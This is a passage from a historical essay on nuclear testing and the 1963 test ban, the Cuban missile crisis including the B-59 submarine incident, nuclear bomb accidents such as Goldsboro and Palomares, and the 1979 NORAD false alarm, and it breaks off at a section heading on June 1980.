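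Albert Latter of RAND had also worked out how to hide a test by "decoupling" it, or exploding the bomb in a cavity so large that little of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. In theory this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and many officials therefore thought the scheme impractical. But Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

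### How many inspections?

The United States proposed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it asked the Soviet Union to allow about 20 visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Twenty visits would have been enough to check a fifth of the tremors above a certain size that the United States expected to be unable to identify.

Suppose a government holds one secret test a year for five years, and inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Twenty visits among 100 tremors give a 20% chance of catching each test, so the chance of catching at least one is

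1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%

The number of earthquakes matters as much as the number of visits:

| Visits a year | Chance of catching the cheat, 100 tremors a year | Chance with 40 tremors a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 32% |
| 8 | 34% | 67% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% |

If the true number of tremors was 40, eight visits would be as effective as 20 under the higher estimate. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten in 1962, as better data came in, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five. Inspectors could have improved these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors. But the physicist Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation, thought an inspection had very little chance of finding the evidence even in the right area.

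The gap between three inspections and five was too small to explain the deadlock by itself. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and Eisenhower had indeed valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The position was weak, and he had boasted of missiles he did not have. American negotiators also had to satisfy conservative senators who wanted a system that nobody could cheat. As in 1946, the inspections that one side needed for reassurance looked dangerous to the other.

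The pause in testing ended during the Berlin crisis. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. The United States began underground tests two weeks later and resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries set off 264 megatons, about 60% of the total yield of all atmospheric tests.

### The agreement of 1963

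The United States had proposed banning all but underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager for an agreement. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech that Khrushchev admired. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the limited ban because it would avoid the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in 12 days, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August.

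The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that it also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each country could check on the others with its own instruments. Debris from a test in the air drifts abroad, where it endangers people but also makes the test easy to detect. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal had also relied on tests being detectable from abroad.

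### Fear of fallout and fear of China

Private records show that public opinion mattered to American leaders. In 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked colleagues whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Before the 1962 test series, Kennedy wanted one Nevada test moved to the end, apparently because he worried that someone would photograph the mushroom cloud.

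But public pressure could not preserve the moratorium. In October 1961 the United Nations General Assembly urged Khrushchev not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, and he exploded it anyway. He also dismissed Sakharov's argument that some of the Soviet tests were unnecessary, saying he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people.

Both governments had other reasons to sign. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and above all a nuclear-armed China. He told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. He did, however, want to isolate China diplomatically, and he worried about West Germany getting the bomb. American officials also believed their country was ahead in weapons design. Robert McNamara advised Kennedy in 1962 that a complete ban would probably favour the United States,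 while a limited one would let it keep testing underground.

Fear of fallout best explains why governments kept returning to the talks, and why a treaty that still allowed underground testing could count as a success. It explains the timing less well, since the protests had begun nine years earlier, while the Cuban crisis and the split between Moscow and Beijing were more recent. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

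### Cleaner air, more bombs

The treaty worked well as a public health measure. The three signatories had exploded 409 megatons in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, and they stopped testing there. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but added only 31 megatons between them.

The treaty did little to slow the arms race. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025) counts 2,069 nuclear tests, about three-quarters of them underground. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the United States and the Soviet Union develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Some of these tests leaked, including Baneberry in Nevada in 1970, which sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. American officials suspected Soviet leaks too, but the two governments had an informal understanding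 not to criticise each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The campaign for a complete ban probably lost much of its force once people no longer had to worry about fallout in their milk.

### Counting the deaths

Estimates of the death toll from fallout range from about 11,000 to 4 million. The low figure, from a tentative American government study cited by Burr and Montford, covers only deaths in the United States from tests in the 1950s. In *Nuclear Weapons 60 Years On*, Michael Christ of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimates 430,000 fatal cancers worldwide from American tests up to 1963. Casey-Maslen and Østern, in a study for the humanitarian group Norwegian People's Aid, estimate that all atmospheric tests will cause at least 2 million cancer deaths over time. Including other diseases, the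 total is at least 4 million premature deaths, according to AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026).

Much of the difference depends on how far into the future each estimate looks. Von Hippel uses United Nations figures for the total dose to humanity, measured in person-sieverts (one sievert shared among any number of people). Carbon-14 accounts for 26 million and fission products such as strontium-90 for about 4 million. Each sievert causes between 0.05 and 0.2 cancers, and about half of cancers are fatal:

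30 million × 0.05 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 750,000 to 3 million deaths

About 90% of the carbon-14 dose will come after 2050, spread over thousands of years. Without that portion, the total falls to about 6.6 million person-sieverts, or 165,000 to 660,000 deaths. The estimate for the distant future assumes a world population of 10 billion and no improvement in cancer treatment.

All these worldwide figures also assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. The fission products gave the average person alive in 1963 about 1.25 millisieverts over a lifetime, roughly what people receive from natural sources in six months. No study could detect the resulting cancers among the many with other causes. If very small doses do less harm than assumed, the true toll could be far lower.

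Evidence from people who lived near the test sites is much firmer. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, a study of people around the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, found that cancer deaths rose with dose, as an earlier study had also found. If risk is proportional to dose even at low doses, a reasonable estimate is that fallout will have killed a few hundred thousand people worldwide by 2050. On the same assumption, each further year of testing at the pace of 1961 and 1962 would have added nearly a third to the eventual toll.

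### Testing since October 2025

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The United States and China signed it but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since the 1990s, most recently in 2017.

In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads and already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. People disagreed about whether Trump meant explosive tests or missile tests, and statements by senior officials did not settle the matter. Experts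 interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge.

The current dispute is mostly about very small explosions. The 1996 treaty allows experiments with too little nuclear material to sustain a chain reaction, but not "hydronuclear" ones, which produce a brief chain reaction and a tiny yield. Monitoring stations can reliably detect tests above about one kiloton, whereas in 1960 American negotiators thought they could police only those above 20 or so. Below one kiloton, decoupling is still a worry. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation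 By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion, a kind of test that China is accused of holding in secret.

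## The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Two weeks later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Both leaders wanted to avoid a war. But on 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, men far from Washington and Moscow did several things that might have started a war, and the leaders learned of them late or not at all.

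### Forty launchers and not enough palm trees

Khrushchev proposed sending the missiles in May 1962, a year after the CIA's failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok draw on newly released Soviet records to argue that he feared a second, successful invasion and resented American assertiveness in Europe. The fear of invasion was reasonable, because the United States continued covert operations against Cuba after the Bay of Pigs. American files that the National Security Archive obtained in 1989 detail these operations.

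The missiles would also have improved a weak Soviet position. The *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962) included 24 launchers for medium-range R-12 missiles and 16 for longer-range R-14s in its plan. The Soviet Union had about 38 ICBM launchers at home that summer, so the 40 in Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers that could hit the United States.

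On 22 October Khrushchev told his colleagues that the whole purpose of the deployment was to deter an attack on Cuba. He probably meant it, because he had also sent about 42,000 troops and many short-range nuclear weapons, which were useful mainly against a landing. But he also had reason to claim a defensive motive, since he had just learned that Kennedy was about to speak on television.

The scheme depended on secrecy. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who surveyed the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart, covering a sixteenth of the ground. Radchenko and Zubok think the news never reached Khrushchev. Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, which follows their article closely, adds that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked an adviser under the table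 for starting to warn Khrushchev about U-2s. Moscow twice refused requests from the commander in Cuba to move some of the sites.

### Strike, invade or blockade

Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October and met secretly for most of a week with a group of advisers known as the ExComm. Many of them wanted to bomb the missile sites, perhaps as the first step of an invasion. Others preferred a naval blockade, which would stop more weapons arriving but do nothing about those already there.

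Nobody could promise Kennedy that an air strike would destroy every missile. American officials had located only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles on the island, according to documents described by The Badger Herald (2002), so a strike that destroyed every known missile would still have left nine. An air strike would also have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might have retaliated in Berlin or Turkey. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to negotiate first and consider trading American missile sites in Europe, as Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts.

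Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine", because a blockade is an act of war. Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back, but crews in Cuba kept working, and by nightfall on 27 October all 24 R-12 launchers were ready. The blockade was close to what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. It gave Khrushchev time to retreat, but it also brought American and Soviet forces into contact at sea.

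### The secret half of the bargain

On 26 October Khrushchev suggested in a private letter that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second, public letter arrived the next morning and also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Kennedy's advisers wonder which letter is the real offer. Kennedy accepted the first letter's terms in writing and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to deal with the demand about Turkey in person.

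Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night (1962), Kennedy said the president could remove the Jupiters in four or five months but could not say so publicly because that would tear NATO apart. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, though he called this a request and not an ultimatum. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would dismantle the missiles.

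American officials denied for 26 years that the Jupiters had been part of a deal. Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, President Kennedy misled three former presidents about the deal, according to the History News Network. On 30 October Robert Kennedy handed back a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned Turkey, because he wanted nothing on paper. His memoir, published in 1969, said he had told Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter and the memoir's editor, admitted that the original diary was "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the passage. The National Security Archive prints his admission beside the accounts of McGeorge Bundy and Dean Rusk, who still maintained that Robert Kennedy had passed on information and not a promise.

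Dobrynin's cable is better evidence than the memoirs because he wrote it at once, for a government that was about to act on it. Historian Barton Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* calls Kennedy's offer a "hedged promise", which seems right as a description of the wording. In practice it was a trade, and the Jupiter missiles left Turkey the following April.

### Saturday 27 October

Before dawn, Fidel Castro sent Khrushchev a message asking him to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev was appalled and privately questioned Castro's sanity. At about the same time, an American aircraft detected the Soviet submarine B-59 south-west of Bermuda.

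At 10 a.m. Washington time, a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson entered Cuban airspace. At 11:20 two Soviet missiles shot it down, killing Anderson. Senior Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without asking Moscow. Malinovsky (1962) signed his report to Khrushchev more than sixteen hours later, and in it he presented the shooting as a way to stop the Americans getting the plane's photographs. Five hours after that, when a settlement was close, he told the commander in Cuba that he had been "too hasty".

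Around midday a second U-2, sampling the air over the Arctic for radiation, lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. The northern lights had blinded the pilot, according to MiGFlug's *The Nights the World Almost Ended*. Soviet fighters climbed to intercept him, and American F-102s carrying nuclear weapons took off to meet him. The U-2 got out safely. As Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for the last reconnaissance before an attack.

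That afternoon Kennedy's military advisers pressed him to retaliate for Anderson's death, but he held back. His brother met Dobrynin at 7:45 p.m. while American destroyers were still dropping explosive charges around B-59, which surfaced within the next two hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been meeting for much of the day without knowing about the charges, according to a National Security Archive essay reposted on the blog Diplomatizzando.

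### What happened on B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines on their way to Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about the warheads. They planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, and Kennedy worried on 24 October that a crew might mistake the charges for an attack.

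By the evening of the 27th, B-59's batteries were almost flat. The temperature was between 45 and 60°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also on board.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team, gave the best-known account, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Arkhipov spoke about the episode in public only once, at a conference in 1997, and the Center for International Maritime Security has republished the talk. The National Security Archive (2022) adds the version told by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Peace News summarises the memories of the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, as reported in Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*.

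| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied | What stopped him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orlov | On board | Under water | He mastered his anger and surfaced after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Mentions no such order | Searchlights blinded him, and by the time he could see, it was clear that a plane was firing past the submarine and not at it |
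| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | A signaller blocked the stairway down, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | On board | Once under water and again after surfacing | Arkhipov saw the Americans signal an apology and shouted down to stop |

None of the accounts in the table describes a vote on firing the torpedo. In the popular story, three officers had to agree, two were in favour, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells it that way but notes that the details are controversial. It is also unclear whether three officers had the power to decide. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) cites a Russian journalist who interviewed the submariners and found that only a special order from the defence minister could release the weapon.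 The National Security Archive (2012) reports oral instructions that let captains use it if an attack holed the submarine.

The witnesses also disagree about how far Savitsky got. In Ketov's version the order never reached the torpedo officer, but Leonenko, who was the torpedo officer, remembered preparations that someone then had to stop. Arkhipov claimed that American aircraft fired more than 300 shells around the submarine, but Drent doubts this because the carrier's planes had no guns. A signaller on the destroyer *Cony* recalled a different plane dropping blinding flares for its cameras, which the submarine's crew may have taken for gunfire. Accounts also conflict on whether Savitsky knew what the explosive charges meant. Drent says Moscow passed on the American signalling procedure and B-59 received it, but surviving captains told the National Security Archive that they never got the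 message.

Three men who were on board describe an order to prepare the torpedo, so Savitsky very probably gave one, although all three spoke decades later. Even so, he would not yet have ordered the crew to fire. Arkhipov's role is harder to establish, because he never claimed it and none of the other witnesses saw what happened between the two men on the tower. He was an experienced officer standing beside a frightened captain, and he plausibly calmed Savitsky down. The claim that he alone vetoed the launch is much more doubtful. Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, made the line that Arkhipov "saved the world" famous in 2002, and he introduced it as "the sound bite", according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

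### What each side did not know

The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, so Soviet leaders may not have known about it either. Other gaps in what the two governments knew were just as serious.

| Who did not know | What they did not know | Why it mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 98 short-range nuclear warheads were in Cuba or on a ship in port there | An invasion might have met nuclear weapons |
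| Washington | The submarines carried nuclear torpedoes | Signalling charges were far riskier than they looked |
| Washington | The R-12 warheads were 70 to 300 miles from their launchers | The missiles were at least ten hours from firing |
| Moscow | The missile sites were easy to see from the air | The plan relied on surprise |
| Moscow | Its officers were about to shoot down a U-2 | They might have provoked an air strike |
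| B-59's crew | Whether war had begun | Savitsky thought it might have |

Some of this ignorance may have made war less likely. If Kennedy's advisers had known how far the R-12 warheads were from the missiles, those who wanted an air strike would have had a much stronger case, and they would still have known nothing about the short-range weapons.

### What an invasion would have met

The National Security Archive (2013) has reconstructed the Soviet arsenal in Cuba from military records. It held 80 nuclear warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and six nuclear bombs for aircraft. American analysts spotted the Lunas on 25 October but discounted the possibility that they had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in an invasion if no nuclear weapons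 were used. Soviet cruise missiles could have destroyed the American base at Guantánamo in a few minutes.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders could have used these weapons without orders. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had orally authorised them to do so if the Americans landed. Malinovsky never signed the written order to that effect, dated 8 September 1962. Radchenko and Zubok, quoted in *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Haas, 2023), doubt that the commanders had this authority. After a meeting on the night of 22 October, Soviet leaders told the commanders not to use any nuclear weapon without an order from Moscow, and Malinovsky repeated the ban on 27 October.

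The ban is good evidence of what Khrushchev wanted, but weaker evidence of what Soviet troops would have done under bombardment during a landing, because their commanders could launch the short-range weapons without codes from Moscow. On the day Malinovsky repeated the ban, officers in the same force shot down a U-2 on their own authority. At their meeting on 22 October, Soviet leaders had discussed using the weapons against a landing, so Khrushchev might also have given the order himself. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired the weapons in the first salvo. That seems too confident, but an American president could not sensibly have relied on Soviet forces holding their fire.

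The short-range warheads stayed in Cuba for a month after the public settlement, and Moscow at first meant to leave them there and train Cubans to operate the weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, spent November negotiating in Havana. He decided against this plan after Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes and told his envoy at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. Mikoyan then told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade giving such weapons to another country, though he had probably made the law up. The last warheads left on 1 December, and American intelligence had never detected them.

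### Between one in three and even

Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. At those odds, if a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, the brinkmanship condition sets the cost of yielding against an expected toll of

100 million × 1/3 to 1/2 = 33 to 50 million deaths

Leaving the missiles in Cuba seems unlikely to have harmed the United States nearly that much, since some Soviet missiles could already reach American cities and more were coming.

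Kennedy may not have meant the figure literally, and he may have been weighing the risk one day at a time. A total risk of one in three over thirteen days is about 3% a day, and an even chance is about 5% a day. A leader who expects his rival to give way tomorrow may accept a 3% risk tonight, and do the same every night for two weeks. But if a war would kill 100 million people, a 3% risk of it still amounts to three million expected deaths.

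Kennedy's actions on 27 October fit the condition better than his estimate of the odds of war does. He looked for a less damaging way to yield and found one in giving up the Jupiter missiles, which were vulnerable and nearly obsolete. Secrecy further reduced the political damage by protecting him from critics at home and in NATO. But his estimate was a guess, made without knowing about the warheads on the beaches or in the submarines, and estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war that rely on it share that weakness.

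### Superiority, fear or luck

Many Americans concluded that Khrushchev backed down because the United States was stronger. It had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, and overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. That advantage helps explain why Khrushchev gave up more than Kennedy did, and why he was ready by 25 October to exchange the missiles for an American promise not to invade Cuba. But American superiority had not deterred him from sending the missiles, and was probably one of his reasons for doing so. It also did not make Kennedy feel safe enough to refuse a trade.

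The story that toughness won the crisis lasted partly because so few people knew about the trade. Americans drew on that story in later policy, including the carefully measured escalation in Vietnam, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024).

Fear explains the settlement better. Both leaders came to believe they might lose control, and each made a concession he had earlier hoped to avoid. Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin of a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. Deterrence worked in this sense, though only after a week in which both sides took great risks. Nobody knows how long the restraint would have lasted because, as Bernstein notes, the documents do not establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

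Radchenko and Zubok put more weight on "pure chance", and the evidence from 27 October supports them. However cautious Kennedy and Khrushchev were, they could not guide a lost pilot out of Soviet airspace or reach Savitsky in his submarine. Chance alone would not have removed the missiles, but it mattered because the two leaders needed another day to reach an agreement, and several people they did not control could have deprived them of that day.

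### A teleprinter line to Moscow

The two governments exchanged messages too slowly. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

On 20 June 1963, about six weeks before the test ban treaty, American and Soviet diplomats signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct line, commonly called the hotline, which opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter links, not the red telephone people imagine. The main link ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes.

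The hotline could have helped with the confusion over Khrushchev's two letters, or let Kennedy explain the stray U-2. It would not have helped B-59, which could barely communicate with its own navy. The hotline was first used in a crisis in June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin used it to keep American and Soviet fleets from misreading each other during the Arab-Israeli war.

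## Bomb accidents and false alarms, 1961–1983

Nuclear dangers also arose outside crises like that of October 1962. American aircraft accidentally dropped hydrogen bombs, and American and Soviet computers gave false warnings of attack. None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion or a war, but scholars of accidents disagree about how much the safeguards contributed to that outcome.

### Always and never

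A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to explode when it gives the order and never otherwise. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, takes this formulation from the journalist Eric Schlosser and points out that the two demands can conflict, because every switch or lock that might prevent an accident might also stick when the crew needs the bomb to work.

Suppose several safety switches must all close before a bomb can explode. Each has a 1% chance of sticking open when the crew wants it to close, and a 10% chance of closing by itself in a crash.

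| Number of switches | Chance of failing when ordered | Chance of exploding in a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.01% |

With these made-up figures, extra switches are well worth adding, since three more make an accidental explosion a thousand times less likely and lower reliability by only three points. But the calculation holds only if the switches fail independently, and a crash can close several at once.

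Fear of a surprise attack pushed designers towards weapons that would always be ready to use. Crews of early bombers carried the nuclear core separately and inserted it in flight, so a bomb lost without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion. By the early 1960s the United States was deploying "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core already inside the explosives. According to the National Security Archive, these weapons were ready immediately, but an accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept some B-52 bombers armed with them in the air around the clock, so that a Soviet strike could not catch them all on the ground.

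### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 one of these B-52s broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. A pin in each bomb kept its internal power off. The crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a cord, and it had to move sideways to come out, so that a fall would not dislodge it. As the aircraft came apart, the twisting of the bomb bay pulled the pin out of one bomb.

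The bomb then went through the same steps as in a deliberate attack. Its power supply started when it left the aircraft. As it fell, pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in it sent the signal to fire. Another switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, blocked the signal because they had left it set to "safe".

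Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, reviewed the 1961 Goldsboro accident in 1969. He found that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed, and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. An electrical jolt could easily have shorted that switch, according to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*. Sandia engineers acknowledged in an internal film that such switches had operated by accident in more than thirty other incidents. The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the impact left its switch in the "armed" position, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*.

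Nobody can calculate a probability from the thirty-odd failures without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. But Jones's count probably makes the bomb look safer than it was. The pressure switches and the timer were there to detect a genuine drop, and a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft meets the same conditions. Once the pin was out, those devices offered almost no protection, so the bomb belonged in the top row of the table above, even though it seemed to belong in the bottom one.

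Wellerstein estimates that an explosion at ground level would have spread deadly fallout over nearly a thousand square miles. Part of the second bomb, containing highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, on the coast of Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. One bomb landed in the sea, and the US Navy took about eighty days to find and recover it.

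Two years later, a fire forced the crew to abandon a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The aircraft hit the sea ice, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs blew up and contaminated the area. The bomber had been circling Thule to monitor the base's early warning radar. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that a crash into the radar itself, or a nuclear explosion beside it, could have looked like the start of a war to officers in Colorado.

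The last of the three accidents began in September 1980, when a technician servicing a Titan II missile in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded more than eight hours later, killing one airman and throwing its 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. The Defense Department lists 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons, and none produced a nuclear explosion.

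### Three slow reforms

Airborne alert was the easiest practice to stop, yet it continued for seven years after the Goldsboro accident. At a meeting in January 1963, Robert McNamara said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion there. He tried to end the flights in 1966, after the Palomares accident, but the Joint Chiefs objected that a surprise attack could not destroy bombers already in the air, and he settled for fewer flights. The Thule accident ended them almost immediately. By then the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos and submarines, so it gave up much less security than it would have in 1961.

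Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until the crew enters a code that it receives only with an authorised order. They guard mainly against theft and unauthorised use. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were alarmed to find American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry guarding them. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, but some short-range weapons still lacked them in the mid-1970s.

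The services feared that the code might not arrive. Wohlstetter had already counted receiving the order to fire among his six hurdles. Now an enemy who destroyed the command centres could make every locked weapon unusable at once. For this reason, the Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that every crew would have it. The Air Force has denied this.

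The third reform was a numerical standard. In 1968 the Pentagon decided that a new weapon should have less than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident, and less than one in a billion over its life in normal conditions. If all 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list had involved weapons that met the first figure, the chance of any nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000.

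Testing could not prove that the risk was below one in a million, because engineers would have to crash about three million bombs without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. They had to argue from the design instead. Sandia sealed the firing circuit off from stray electricity behind a switch that responds only to a complicated signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate. Inside the barrier, it put a vital part that fails early in a fire, which disables the bomb before the switch can melt. The three devices that failed at Goldsboro did not require such a signal, and an ordinary fall was enough to operate them.

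The first bombs with this system entered service in 1977, but the standard did not require the Air Force to rebuild older weapons. Refits cost money and took bombs off alert, and commanders could argue that the old ones had never exploded by accident and would soon be retired. Some weapons without the new protection stayed on bombers ready for take-off until 1990, 22 years after the Pentagon set the standard.

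### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

A false warning could be as dangerous as a faulty bomb, since it might lead a government to fire its nuclear weapons. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. By the 1970s satellites could detect the heat of a Soviet launch and give 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attack, combined the satellite and radar reports.

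On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes a convincing pattern, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and missile silos. The pattern was convincing because it came from software written to simulate a realistic Soviet attack for testing the computers. That software had somehow reached the live displays.

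Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD concluded after eight minutes that the alarm was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews had gone to their highest alert by then. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

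Eight minutes was fast enough to identify a false alarm of an ICBM attack, but it would have been too slow for missiles from submarines off the American coast, which gave three to seven minutes' warning. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The fix was a separate test centre, away from the live system.

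Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

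The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled a call in the middle of the night reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. By his account, he was a minute from waking the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. Robert Gates, who worked for him, dated this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980. The numbers fit June somewhat better, because one command's screens showed 2,020 missiles then. Notes Brzezinski's military assistant made at the time raise doubts about whether the calls happened as he described.

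### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

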